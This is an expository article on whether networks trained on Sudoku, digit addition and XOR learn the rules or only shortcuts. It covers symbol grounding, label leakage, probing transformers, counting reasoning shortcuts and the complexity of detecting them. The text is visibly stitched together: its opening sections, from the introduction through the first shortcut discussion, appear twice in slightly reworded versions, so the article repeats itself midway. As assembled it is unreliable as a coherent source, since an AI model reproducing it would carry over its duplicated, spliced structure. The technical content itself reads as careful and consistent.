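# Do neural networks trained on constraint puzzles learn the rules or only shortcuts?

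## Constraint puzzles, neuro-symbolic systems and what "learning the rules" means

Constraint puzzles, such as Sudoku, require choosing values for many unknowns without breaking a fixed set of rules. Machine-learning researchers use them to test whether neural networks can learn to reason. The rules are short and exact, and an answer is quick to check, but finding one can take a long search. A typical experiment trains a network on solved puzzles, sometimes with the digits shown as handwritten images, and then counts how many new puzzles it solves. When the score is high, researchers often write that the network has learned the rules. But it may instead have learned a shortcut, an unintended way of scoring well on the training task that fails when conditions change.

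### Sudoku as a constraint satisfaction problem

A constraint satisfaction problem has variables, the values each variable may take, and constraints on which combinations of values may occur together. A solution gives every variable a value and violates no constraint. A single problem, such as one Sudoku puzzle, is called an instance. With finitely many values, the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly for every instance. Practical solvers combine propagation (crossing out values that other variables already exclude) with backtracking search (guessing a value, following the consequences, and undoing the guess if it leads to a contradiction).

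In Sudoku the variables are the 81 cells and the values are the digits 1 to 9. Each of the 27 rows, columns and 3×3 boxes must contain nine different digits. *Redundant Sudoku Rules* (Demoen and Garcia de la Banda, 2012) breaks these 27 rules into pairwise ones of the form "these two cells must differ". Each cell has 20 peers (8 in its box, 6 more in its row and 6 more in its column). Since each pair includes two cells, there are 81 × 20 / 2 = 810 pairwise rules.

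Not all 810 pairwise constraints are necessary. In a band of three boxes side by side, if the three rows and the left and right boxes obey the rules, the middle box must too. Each digit occurs three times in the band, once in each row. One of the three is in the left box and one is in the right, so the last must be in the middle. By extending this argument, Demoen and Garcia de la Banda proved that removing certain sets of six of the 27 rules leaves the solutions unchanged, but removing any seven does not. They also found sets of 648 pairwise constraints that have exactly the same solutions as the 810, and conjectured that no smaller set does. Several different lists of rules therefore define the same puzzle, which makes it harder to say whether a network has learned "the rules of Sudoku".

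A given is a cell that is already filled in when the puzzle starts. A published puzzle has only one solution, which requires at least 17 givens. Many studies use the number of givens as a rough measure of difficulty, treating puzzles with fewer givens as harder.

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the constraint satisfaction problem in which every variable is true or false and every constraint is a clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. For example, three variables A, B and C might have the clauses "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". If A is true, the second clause makes C true and the third then makes B false. If A is false, the first clause makes B true and the third then makes C false. Two of the eight possible assignments are therefore solutions. Sudoku translates into SAT with 729 variables, one for each statement of the form "this cell holds this digit".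 Each pairwise constraint becomes nine clauses, one per digit, and 81 further clauses require every cell to hold a digit. This translation is relevant because some of the trainable systems, such as the network layer SATNet, work on a softened version of SAT.

### What the systems receive and what they must learn

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with an explicit logical or constraint-solving component. These systems differ considerably in what their designers supply and what the system must learn from training, so "it learned the rules" means something different in each case.

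In some of them the designers supply the rules and the network learns only perception. DeepProbLog, which joins neural networks to a probabilistic logic language, and NeurASP, which does the same with another logic language, belong here. The standard exercise is digit addition: the system sees two images of handwritten digits and, in training, only their sum. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the common design. A concept extractor turns each image into probabilities over concepts (the symbols 0 to 9), and an inference layer adds up the probability of every combination that the rules allow for the observed label:

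$$P(\text{sum}=9)=\sum_{a=0}^{9} P(\text{first image is } a)\,P(\text{second image is } 9-a)$$

Suppose the images show a 4 and a 5. The extractor gives the first image probability 0.8 of being a 4 and 0.2 of being a 3, and the second 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.3 of being a 6. The sum 9 then has probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Training pushes this probability towards 1, which can happen by raising the probability of either (4, 5) or (3, 6). In this example, only the extractor's current probabilities favour the correct pair. Learning which images stand for which symbols is called symbol grounding, and it is all this system has to learn, because arithmetic is built in.

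Symbolic Sudoku reverses the arrangement, since the system is given the digits and has to learn the rules from solved grids. Defresne, Barbe and Schiex (2023), in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning*, built a system for this task that is unusually easy to inspect. A small network receives the coordinates of two cells and outputs a 9×9 table of costs, one for each pair of digits the cells might hold. Of the 3,240 pairs of cells in a grid, 810 share a row, column or box. Their tables should have positive costs on the diagonal, where the digits are equal, and zeros elsewhere. The tables for the other 2,430 pairs should contain only zeros. At test time, an exact solver uses the tables and the given digits to find the grid with the lowest total cost. In a purely neural system with no separate solver, a single network has to replace both the tables and the search.

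In visual Sudoku the givens are images, and the system must learn the digits and the rules together. The training target is the completed grid, which includes the givens. If the loss compares the system's output with the whole target, every image of a 3 comes with the label 3, and the task becomes easier because perception is now ordinary supervised learning. This is label leakage: the network receives information about the intermediate answers although the task description suggests that it has none. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) avoid it by hiding the givens from the target, but this requires calling an exact solver for every training sample to fill in the hidden cells. The 2023 version left the givens visible.

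### Three readings of the claim

"The system has learned the rules" can mean at least three things:

1. *Correct answers*: it answers correctly on every instance that the rules cover.
2. *Readable rules*: a person can read the constraints out of its parameters.
3. *Causal use*: its computation depends on the constraints, so that interfering with whatever encodes them changes the answers in the way the rules predict.

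Most papers report correct answers on a sample of puzzles, which doesn't establish that a network can solve every instance. Accuracy can be much lower on grids with far fewer givens than those in the test set. In a comparison that Defresne and colleagues published in 2025, a diffusion model solved 99.2–100% of grids with about 34 givens on average but 0.2% of grids with 17, even though the rules were the same.

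Readable rules can close this gap if the system also has an exact solver. Once someone has checked that the tables contain the right constraints and no others, the system will solve any Sudoku, and the test set only checks the programming. Defresne and colleagues make roughly this argument for their 2023 system. They also ran a stricter test on puzzles with several solutions. After they rounded the learned costs to "allowed" or "forbidden", the solver could list all the solutions of every test puzzle, which a network that only tends to produce some valid grid can't be relied on to do.

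The same paper compares two training losses for the same kind of network, and both versions solved all 1,000 of the hardest test puzzles. With a loss designed to keep redundant constraints, all 810 constraints appeared in the network's tables. The other loss runs the exact solver during training and penalises the network for wrong grids. With that loss, several of the 810 were missing, depending on the random starting point. If "readable rules" means all 810, the second version had not learned the rules, even though it solved every test puzzle. That verdict seems too harsh, because the missing constraints were redundant and more than 648 always remained. A fairer standard is whether the constraints in the parameters have the same solutions as the official list, though this is harder to check than whether all 810 are present.

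The opposite failure occurs in visual Sudoku, where the givens are images. The 2023 system learned the correct rules but still solved only 76% of the hard grids, because its digit reader was 97.6% accurate and each hard grid has 17 digits to read. The chance of reading all 17 correctly is about 0.976 to the 17th power, or 66%, and in the experiment about 67% of the grids came out right without any correction. The solver got the other nine percentage points or so by overriding misread digits.

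Showing causal use requires a different sort of evidence, particularly for networks that have no solver and no cost tables. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. They first fitted probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a fact about the board from the network's internal activity. Probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit reached perfect accuracy in the middle layers. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. They then changed the internal state to encode that a digit was already in the row, column and box of the cell where the network was about to place it. The network's preferred move changed in 99% of cases, which is decent evidence that it uses the facts on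 which the rules operate. A network can use those facts and still make mistakes, though. This one failed on 2.5% of the test grids, so if learning the rules requires solving every grid correctly, it has not learned them.

Systems such as DeepProbLog come with their rules, so their logic is readable and they use it by construction. It is still unclear whether the symbols in those rules mean what their names suggest.

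### Where shortcuts come in

A shortcut can come from the data and the loss, from perception, or from the solver. Distinguishing these sources matters because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

The training data and loss can reward a network for learning only some of the rules, as Defresne and colleagues found with Sudoku in 2023. A standard loss for their kind of model scores the network on predicting one cell from the other 80 cells of the solved grid. The row alone is enough to do this, because the answer is the one digit missing from it. Once the network had learned the constraints for rows (or only those for columns, or for boxes), its loss could hardly fall any further, and its estimates of the remaining constraints stayed at zero. The system then solved no real puzzles, where a row may hold only two givens. I would not call this a failure of the network in any interesting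 sense, because it did what the loss rewarded. The researchers fixed the problem by ignoring ten randomly chosen cells at each training step, so that the row was often not enough and the network also needed the column and the box.

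## Constraint puzzles, neuro-symbolic systems and what "learning the rules" means

Constraint puzzles, such as Sudoku, require choosing values for many unknowns without breaking a fixed set of rules. Machine-learning researchers use them to test whether neural networks can learn to reason, because the rules are short and exact, and answers are quick to check but can take a long search to find. A typical experiment trains a network on solved puzzles, sometimes with the digits shown as handwritten images, and then counts how many new puzzles it solves. When the score is high, researchers often write that the network has learned the rules. It may instead have learned a shortcut, which is an unintended way of scoring well on the training task that fails when conditions change.

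### Sudoku as a constraint satisfaction problem

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each variable, and constraints on which combinations of values are allowed. A solution gives every variable a value without violating any constraint. A single problem, such as one Sudoku puzzle, is called an instance. The general problem is NP-complete when each variable has finitely many possible values, so checking a proposed solution is easy, but no known method finds one quickly for every instance. Practical solvers combine propagation (crossing out values that other variables already exclude) with backtracking search (guessing a value, following the consequences, and undoing the guess if it leads to a contradiction).

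In Sudoku the variables are the 81 cells and the values are the digits 1 to 9. Each of the 27 rows, columns and 3×3 boxes must contain nine different digits. Demoen and Garcia de la Banda (2012), in *Redundant Sudoku Rules*, break these 27 rules into pairwise ones of the form "these two cells must differ". Each cell must differ from 20 others, with 8 in its box, 6 more in its row and 6 more in its column. Since 81 × 20 counts each pair twice, there are 810 pairwise rules.

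Not all 810 pairwise constraints are necessary. Take a band of three boxes side by side, in which the three rows and the left and right boxes obey the rules. Every digit occurs three times in the band, once in each row. One of the three is in the left box and one is in the right, so the last must be in the middle box. The rule for the middle box therefore follows from the others. By extending this argument, Demoen and Garcia de la Banda proved that certain sets of six of the 27 rules can be dropped without changing the solutions, but no set of seven can. They also found sets of 648 pairwise constraints that have the same solutions as the 810, and conjectured that no smaller set does. Different lists of rules can thus define the same puzzle, which makes it harder to say whether a network has learned "the rules of Sudoku".

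In Sudoku, a given is a cell that is already filled in at the start. Published puzzles have only one solution, and a unique solution requires at least 17 givens. Many studies use the number of givens as a rough measure of difficulty, treating puzzles with fewer givens as harder.

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is a constraint satisfaction problem in which every variable is true or false. Each constraint is a clause, a list of conditions at least one of which must hold. For example, the variables A, B and C might have the clauses "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". If A is true, the second clause makes C true and the third then makes B false. If A is false, the first clause makes B true and the third then makes C false. So two of the eight possible assignments are solutions. Sudoku translates into SAT with 729 variables, one for each statement of the form "this cell holds this digit".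 Each constraint that two cells differ becomes nine clauses, one per digit, and 81 further clauses require every cell to be filled. The translation matters because some trainable systems, such as the network layer SATNet, work on a softened version of SAT.

### What the systems receive and what they must learn

A neuro-symbolic system joins a neural network to an explicit logical or constraint-solving component. These systems differ in what their designers supply and what they must learn in training, so "it learned the rules" means something different in each case.

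In some of them the designers supply the rules and the network learns only perception. DeepProbLog, which joins neural networks to a probabilistic logic language, and NeurASP, which does the same with another logic language, belong here. The standard exercise is digit addition: the system sees two images of handwritten digits and, in training, only their sum. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the common design. A concept extractor turns each image into probabilities over concepts (the symbols 0 to 9), and an inference layer adds up the probability of every combination that the rules allow for the observed label:

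$$P(\text{sum}=9)=\sum_{a=0}^{9} P(\text{first image is } a)\,P(\text{second image is } 9-a)$$

Suppose the images show a 4 and a 5. The extractor gives the first image probability 0.8 of being a 4 and 0.2 of being a 3, and the second 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.3 of being a 6. The probability that the sum is 9 is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Training pushes this probability towards 1, which can happen through either (4, 5) or (3, 6). In this one example, only the extractor's current probabilities favour the right pair. Learning which images stand for which symbols is called symbol grounding, and it is all the system has to learn here, because the arithmetic is built in.

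In symbolic Sudoku, by contrast, the system receives the digits as symbols and must learn the rules from solved grids. Defresne, Barbe and Schiex (2023), in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning*, built a system for this task that is unusually easy to inspect. A small network takes the coordinates of two cells and outputs a 9×9 table of penalties, one for each pair of digits the cells might hold. A grid has 3,240 pairs of cells. For the 810 pairs that share a row, column or box, the table should have positive penalties on its diagonal, where the two digits are equal, and zeros elsewhere. For the other 2,430 pairs, every entry should be zero. At test time, an exact solver uses the tables and the given digits to find the grid with the lowest total penalty. A purely neural system can be given the same task without a separate solver, in which case a single network must both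 represent the rules and search for the solution.

In visual Sudoku the givens are images, and the system must learn the digits and the rules together. The training target is the completed grid, which includes the givens. If the loss compares the system's output with the whole target, every image of a 3 comes with the label 3, and perception becomes ordinary supervised learning, which makes the task easier. This is called label leakage, because the network receives information about the intermediate answers although the task description suggests that it has none. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) avoid it by hiding the givens from the target, but they must then call an exact solver for every training sample to fill in the hidden cells. The 2023 version left the givens visible.

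### Three readings of the claim

"The system has learned the rules" can mean at least three things:

1. *Correct answers*: it answers correctly on every instance that the rules cover.
2. *Readable rules*: a person can read the constraints out of its parameters.
3. *Causal use*: its computation depends on the constraints, so that interfering with whatever encodes them changes the answers in the way the rules predict.

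Most papers show that a network answers correctly on a sample of puzzles, which doesn't establish that it would do so on every instance. Some instances have far fewer givens than the grids in the test set, and accuracy on those can be much lower. In a 2025 comparison by Defresne and colleagues, a diffusion model solved 99.2–100% of grids with about 34 givens on average but 0.2% of grids with 17, although the rules were the same.

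Readable rules can close this gap if the system also has an exact solver. Once someone has checked that the tables contain the right constraints and no others, the system will solve any Sudoku, and the test set only checks the programming. Defresne and colleagues make roughly this argument for their 2023 system. They also ran a stricter test on puzzles with several solutions. After they rounded the learned costs to "allowed" or "forbidden", the solver could list all the solutions of every test puzzle. A network that only tends to find some valid grid doesn't give that assurance.

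The same paper shows that the readings can give different verdicts. When the tables were trained with a loss designed to keep redundant constraints in play, all 810 constraints appeared. A different loss runs the exact solver during training and penalises wrong grids. The version trained with it also solved all 1,000 test puzzles, each with only 17 givens, but several of the 810 constraints were missing from its tables, depending on the random starting point. Someone who takes "readable rules" to mean the 810 would say that this version had not learned the rules. That verdict seems too harsh, because the missing constraints were redundant and more than 648 always remained. A fairer standard is whether the constraints in the parameters have the same solutions as the official list, although this is harder to check than whether all 810 are present.

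In visual Sudoku, the 2023 system failed in the opposite way. When the givens were images, it learned the proper rules but solved only 76% of the hard grids, because its digit reader was right 97.6% of the time and a hard grid has 17 digits to read. The chance of reading all 17 correctly is about 0.976 to the 17th power, or 66%, and in the experiment about 67% of the grids came out right without the solver correcting a digit. The solver added the other nine percentage points or so by overriding misread digits.

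Showing that a network causally uses what it represents requires a different kind of evidence, particularly when the network has no solver and no cost tables. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. They first fitted probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact about the board from the network's internal activity. Probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit reached perfect accuracy in the middle layers. This shows only that the information is present, so they tested whether the network uses it by overwriting it. They made the internal state encode that a digit was already in the row, column and box of the cell where the network was about to place it. The network's preferred move changed in 99% of cases,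 which is decent evidence that it uses the facts on which the rules operate. However, the same network failed on 2.5% of the test grids, so it has not learned the rules if learning them requires solving every grid correctly.

Systems such as DeepProbLog are given their rules, so their logic is readable and they use it by construction. It is still unclear whether their symbols mean what their names suggest.

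### Where shortcuts come in

A shortcut can enter through the data and the loss, through perception, or through the solver. Distinguishing these sources helps because a fix for one often does nothing for the others.

Training data and loss can let a network improve its score without learning all the rules. Defresne and colleagues found an example in 2023 with Sudoku. A standard loss for their kind of model trains the network to predict one cell from the other 80 cells of the solved grid. The row alone is enough for this, because it already shows the other eight digits. Once the network had learned one sufficient family of constraints, such as the rows, its loss could barely fall further, and the other constraints stayed at zero. The system then failed completely on real puzzles, where a row may hold only two givens. They fixed this by ignoring ten randomly chosen cells at each training step,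 so that the row was often not enough and the network needed the column and the box as well.

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts that still yields correct labels under the rules. The usual example for perception is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Marconato and colleagues point out that a system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time, so the confusion doesn't show in its record of stopping and going. The confusion causes errors once a new rule treats the two differently, such as one that lets an emergency vehicle pass a red light. Sudoku is very vulnerable to reasoning shortcuts because its rules require only that symbols differ, and swapping the names of two symbols throughout a grid breaks none of them.

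*Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) tests this on a 4×4 Sudoku whose symbols are photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats. The system was given the rules and, on some or all training boards, the true class of the top-left picture. All eight training runs learned the classes when every board had this clue, but only two of eight did when 20% of boards had it. In the other six, the network's labels satisfied every rule and clue on every training board, but only 5% to 54% of the labels were correct. Random guessing among four classes would give 25%, so 5% looks more like a consistent swap of class names than like noise.

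An exact solver that receives the digit reader's probabilities can correct misread digits when they fit no valid grid. On an easier set of visual Sudokus, with about 36 givens on average, Defresne and colleagues solved 94.1%. A reader with 99.2% accuracy, joined to a perfect solver that treated every reading as correct, would solve only about 75%. This correction is useful in practice, as Defresne and colleagues say, but it means that the share of solved puzzles overstates how well the network reads digits. The size of the overstatement depends on how many givens there are to cross-check. If a trained network replaces the exact solver, it may also learn a procedure that works only on puzzles of the difficulty it has seen in training.

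Some cases fit more than one of these categories. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe a variant of digit addition with three images and no labels, in which the only constraint is that the first two predicted digits add up to the third. Classifying every image as 0 satisfies this constraint, since 0 + 0 = 0. The error appears in perception, but it arises because the loss does not penalize it.

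### Counting correct answers

Researchers score Sudoku systems by cell accuracy, the share of blank cells filled correctly, and by whole-puzzle accuracy, the share of puzzles with every cell correct. The two scores can differ widely for the same system. If errors were independent, a system with 99% cell accuracy would have about a 60% chance of solving a puzzle with 50 blanks, and about a 53% chance with 64 blanks (17 givens). To solve 99% of the 50-blank puzzles, it would need a cell accuracy of about 99.98%.

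Errors are usually not independent. The transformer of Kniazev and Fijalkow had 98.4% cell accuracy and solved 97.5% of grids. If errors were independent, it would have solved only about 45% of grids with 50 blanks. All its wrong cells must be in the 2.5% of grids it failed, so on average about 64% of the cells in a failed grid were wrong (1.6 divided by 2.5). This is the expected pattern for a system that fills cells one after another and builds on its own early mistake. A different system with the same cell accuracy could make single errors in about 80% of its 50-blank grids. Cell accuracy alone does not distinguish the two systems, and a single wrong digit breaks the rules, so whole-puzzle accuracy is the relevant figure for the claim.

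Even a valid new grid may consist of pieces that appeared in the training data. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained generative models on binary images of 36 pixels, divided into groups that must each contain an even number of pixels of one colour (even parity). They scored groups and whole images separately. With six groups of six, a group of random pixels satisfies the rule half the time, but all six groups satisfy it in only one random image in 64. The models produced many valid images that were absent from the training set, but most of the groups in those images had occurred there. Wang and colleagues conclude that the novelty came mainly from recombining memorised groups.

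This conclusion is weaker for small groups. Only 32 six-pixel patterns satisfy the rule, and the 4,096 training images, with six groups each, will have included practically all of them, so a model that had learned parity would also produce only familiar groups. Groups of more than 12 pixels are a better test because the training set covers only a fraction of the valid patterns. At those sizes, the valid groups the models produced were either copies from the training set or about as frequent as expected by chance.

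## Mathematical results on what training data can determine

Test scores only sample a system's behaviour, but when designers fix the rules in advance, some questions about what the system can learn have exact answers before training starts. Given the rules and the combinations of symbols in the training set, one can in principle list every assignment of symbols to images that reproduces every training label. If the list contains only the intended assignment, a system that fits the data perfectly must have learned it. If the list contains others, the labels don't favour the intended one.

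### Defining and counting reasoning shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea. In its setting, every input has a true combination of concepts, g, such as (4, 5) for images of a 4 and a 5. The rules define a function β from combinations to labels, so for addition β(4, 5) = 9. The training data include the label but not g, and the system applies β to whatever combination the network predicts.

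If the network responds only to which digit an image shows, and not to the handwriting, then a map α from true combinations to predicted ones describes everything relevant about it. A network that reads every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6 has α(4, 5) = (3, 6), for instance. The intended α is the identity, which leaves every combination as it is. A reasoning shortcut is any other α that satisfies

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g\in S,$$

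where S is the set of combinations that occur in the training data. To count the maps with perfect labels, go through the set 𝒜 of all maps that the network could represent and keep those that pass:

$$N=\sum_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g\in S\}$$

The identity always passes, so N is at least 1 and the number of shortcuts is N − 1.

The formula needs several assumptions, and they fit digit images better than street scenes. Each input must have exactly one correct combination of concepts, so a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 violates this assumption. Each combination must have exactly one correct label. The rules must be right, and the network's list of symbols must match the real concepts. The formula also assumes that the network is optimal on the whole distribution behind the data, as if it had unlimited training data. It doesn't predict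 how fast a network learns or which surviving map it will end up with. N depends only on which combinations S contains, so adding a million images of combinations already in S doesn't change N.

Real networks output probabilities, so they can also mix maps. Under probabilistic logic, if two maps give perfect labels, any mixture of them (30/70, for example) does too, so two such maps allow infinitely many mixtures. The count of maps is still useful. By a theorem in the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, if N = 1, then no mixture is a shortcut either, and any system with optimal loss has the correct concepts. The theorem requires an inference layer in which splitting probability between two combinations with different labels makes the label less certain. Probabilistic logic and some versions of fuzzy logic meet this requirement.

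### XOR of two bits

XOR labels a pair of bits 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose that each bit appears as an image, that the training data include all four pairs, and that one classifier reads both images. The classifier can treat the two kinds of image in only four ways:

| What the classifier does | (0, 1) becomes | Resulting label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads both correctly | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
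| always outputs 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| always outputs 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| swaps 0 and 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The two constant maps fail on this pair. The swap passes on this pair and the other three, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. So N = 2, and one of the two maps that pass, the swap, is a shortcut. The data already cover all four pairs, so collecting more of the same data cannot help. A single labelled image of a 0 would rule out the swap, as would a second task on the same images, such as AND, since the swap changes the AND of (1, 1) from 1 to 0.

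The number of maps that fit the labels depends heavily on the architecture. With a separate classifier for each position, there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible maps, and two fit the labels, because flipping one bit alone reverses every label. A network that reads both images together and can map any pair of bits to any pair has 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. Each pair can go to either of the two pairs that share its label, so 2⁴ = 16 maps fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In general, if M combinations lead to the same label and the network is unrestricted, that label multiplies the number of fitting maps by Mᴹ.

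These numbers are hard to guess from the rule. The 2023 paper uses XOR of three bits, where the label is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three bits changes an odd number of ones to an even number and vice versa, so the swap gives the wrong label for every input. This leaves a shared classifier with only the correct map, while an unrestricted network has 65,536 surviving maps on the same task.

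### Sums of digits from 0 to 4

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through an addition task called MNIST-Half, named after the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. It uses the digits 0 to 4, and its training data contain only the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The same classifier reads every image, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible maps α from digits to symbols, where α(d) is the symbol the classifier gives to images of d.

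The sum 0+0 = 0 forces α(0) = 0, and 0+1 = 1 then forces α(1) = 1. The other two sums share the digit 2. If α(2) = a, they require α(3) = 5 − a and α(4) = 6 − a. All three values must lie between 0 and 4, and 6 − a is at most 4 only if a is at least 2. That leaves a = 2, 3 or 4:

| Image shows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map (a = 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut (a = 3) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
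| Second shortcut (a = 4) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both shortcuts get every training sum right. On 3+4, which is not in the training data, the first gives 2+3 = 5 and the second gives 1+2 = 3.

Several simple changes remove both shortcuts. One is to add any new pair that contains a 2, 3 or 4. The pair 2+2, for instance, requires 2a = 4. Training on the product as well as the sum also works, because the first shortcut turns 2 × 4 = 8 into 3 × 3 = 9 and the second turns 2 × 3 = 6 into 4 × 1 = 4. Requiring different digits to receive different symbols works too, because both shortcuts use some symbol twice. In theory, a penalty for failing to reconstruct the input image encourages a network to meet this requirement. The penalty would not prevent the XOR swap, which already gives different bits different symbols.

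If the data contain all 100 pairs of the digits 0 to 9, a shared classifier that fits every sum must read every digit correctly. The pair d+d requires 2α(d) = 2d, so α(d) = d, and the ten doubles alone are therefore sufficient. The full set of pairs also determines separate classifiers for the two positions. The pair 0+0 forces both to read 0 as 0, and the pairs d+0 and 0+d then determine how each reads the other digits.

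This guarantee disappears if the network processes both images together. It could then output every pair in reverse order, (5, 4) for (4, 5), and still add correctly. By the rule of M to the power M, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps fit all the data. Whether digit addition has reasoning shortcuts therefore depends on the network as much as on the task. Many systems use one digit classifier for every image because it is the obvious design, and readers may credit the arithmetic with preventing many shortcuts that this choice prevents.

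Leaving digit pairs out of the training data brings shortcuts back even with a shared classifier. In the MNIST-EvenOdd benchmark, the training data contain 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. Takemura and colleagues count 35 shortcuts in this benchmark, one of which gives every digit its own symbol.

### Sudoku and other symmetric rules

The rules of Sudoku require only that symbols differ, so a valid grid stays valid under any of the 9! = 362,880 relabellings of its digits. Constraint researchers call this a value symmetry.

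Suppose that a system sees complete grids of handwritten digits and learns only that each grid is valid. If all cells share one classifier, there are 9⁹, or about 387 million, possible maps from digits to symbols. Any map that gives two digits the same symbol puts a repeated symbol in every row, so the first grid excludes it. The 362,880 one-to-one maps are consistent with every grid, and all but one of them are shortcuts. Adding invalid grids labelled "invalid" doesn't exclude any of these maps, because a one-to-one relabelling never changes which cells contain the same digit. If each of the 81 cells had its own classifier and all the grids were valid, an even simpler shortcut would be to ignore the images and always output the same valid grid.

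Breaking the symmetry completely takes eight labels, because (9 − k)! relabellings remain after k of the nine digits are identified. Takemura and colleagues prove general bounds on the number of labels this kind of query needs. For nine symbols and 362,880 candidates, the bounds are at least six labels and at most nine.

Ordinary visual Sudoku mostly avoids the problem because its training target is a solved grid with printed digits. If the classifier swapped 3 and 7 among the givens, a solver with the right rules would also swap them in the blank cells, which would no longer match the target. This mismatch occurs even when researchers hide the givens from the target to prevent label leakage. The network then gets the names of the digits indirectly, through the rules that connect the givens to the blank cells.

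The 4×4 picture Sudoku in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* lies between these cases and shows where the theory's assumption of unlimited data matters. Four classes have 24 relabellings, and clues that cover three of the classes exclude all but the correct one. The clues on 20% of the boards presumably covered at least three classes, yet most runs satisfied every clue but still learned wrong labels. A classifier that treats all pictures of a class alike could not have done this. The networks probably fitted the clued pictures individually and used a different labelling for the rest, which is possible only because the training set was finite.

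Checking for swaps can miss symmetries of this kind. Takemura and colleagues prove that a constraint set without shortcuts must pass such a check, meaning that no exchange of two symbols turns one valid map into another. But they also give a small example of a constraint set that passes the check and still has shortcuts. Three classes receive the symbols 0, 1 and 2, and each symbol must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy this. Rotating all three symbols turns one of these assignments into another, but exchanging two symbols never does.

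Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that their definition of symmetry does not fit some of the benchmarks they applied their framework to. Under that definition, a symmetry relabels one shared set of values everywhere, but these benchmarks mix colours, shapes and other attributes. In CLE4EVR, for example, two objects must match in colour (two possible values), shape (three) and material (two). There are 12 ways to satisfy this rule, and relabelling each attribute separately can turn any of them into any other.

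If one instead numbers the values of each attribute from 0 and requires the same relabelling for all three attributes, only two relabellings are possible. The 12 solutions then fall into six unconnected pairs, and 60 of the 66 ways to pick two solutions look unrelated. Which shapes appear interchangeable depends on their order in a configuration file. Xu's paper is a single-author preprint, but this calculation is correct and short enough to check by hand. It doesn't show that Takemura and colleagues miscounted shortcuts, and Xu doesn't claim it does.

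### The cost of checking for shortcuts

Finding the surviving maps is a constraint satisfaction problem in which the classes of image are the variables, the symbols are the values, and each training combination adds a constraint. Takemura and colleagues use this to show that, when every class must receive a different symbol, deciding whether the intended map is the only valid one is coNP-complete. An alternative map is quick to check and proves that the intended map is not the only one, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no alternative exists.

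The paper outlines a proof that converts any SAT formula into a set of constraints whose shortcuts correspond one to one with the formula's solutions. A fast general test for shortcuts would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any given formula has a solution. Counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting a formula's solutions (#P-complete). Finding the smallest set of extra labels, chosen from a fixed list, that eliminates every shortcut is NP-hard.

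This is less of a problem for digit tasks, because a solver can easily go through the possibilities for ten symbols. Takemura and colleagues tested eight benchmarks with a solver that stopped at 10,000 alternatives, and each run took about half a second or less. Fixing the symbol of one class removed every shortcut from MNIST-Half, while MNIST-EvenOdd required fixing two. In BDD-OIA, a benchmark about driving decisions from dashcam images, their greedy method had to fix all 21 concepts.

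For the benchmarks without digits, Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight synthetic samples instead of the full training data. More data can only remove maps, so a count of zero from a few samples would also hold for the full dataset. The driving benchmark's count of more than 10,000 shows that those few samples are far from determining the concepts, but the full dataset may allow fewer maps.

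### When the system also learns the rules

So far, the function β has been fixed. If the system must learn its own version, β′, the condition for perfect labels becomes β′(α(g)) = β(g), and a wrong α can still produce perfect labels if β′ compensates for it. These cases are called joint reasoning shortcuts, and Takemura and colleagues credit Bortolotti and colleagues with their formal treatment in 2025.

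In digit addition, learning the rules along with the classifier allows many more solutions. If the rules are fixed, the classifier is shared and the training data includes all 100 pairs of digits, only one mapping from digits to symbols fits the labels. If the rules are learned, the classifier can assign the ten symbols to the ten digits in any one-to-one way, provided that the system also learns a matching addition table. This gives 10! = 3,628,800 solutions that predict the correct label for every possible input. The renaming is arguably harmless, since relabelling the classifier's outputs would recover ordinary addition.

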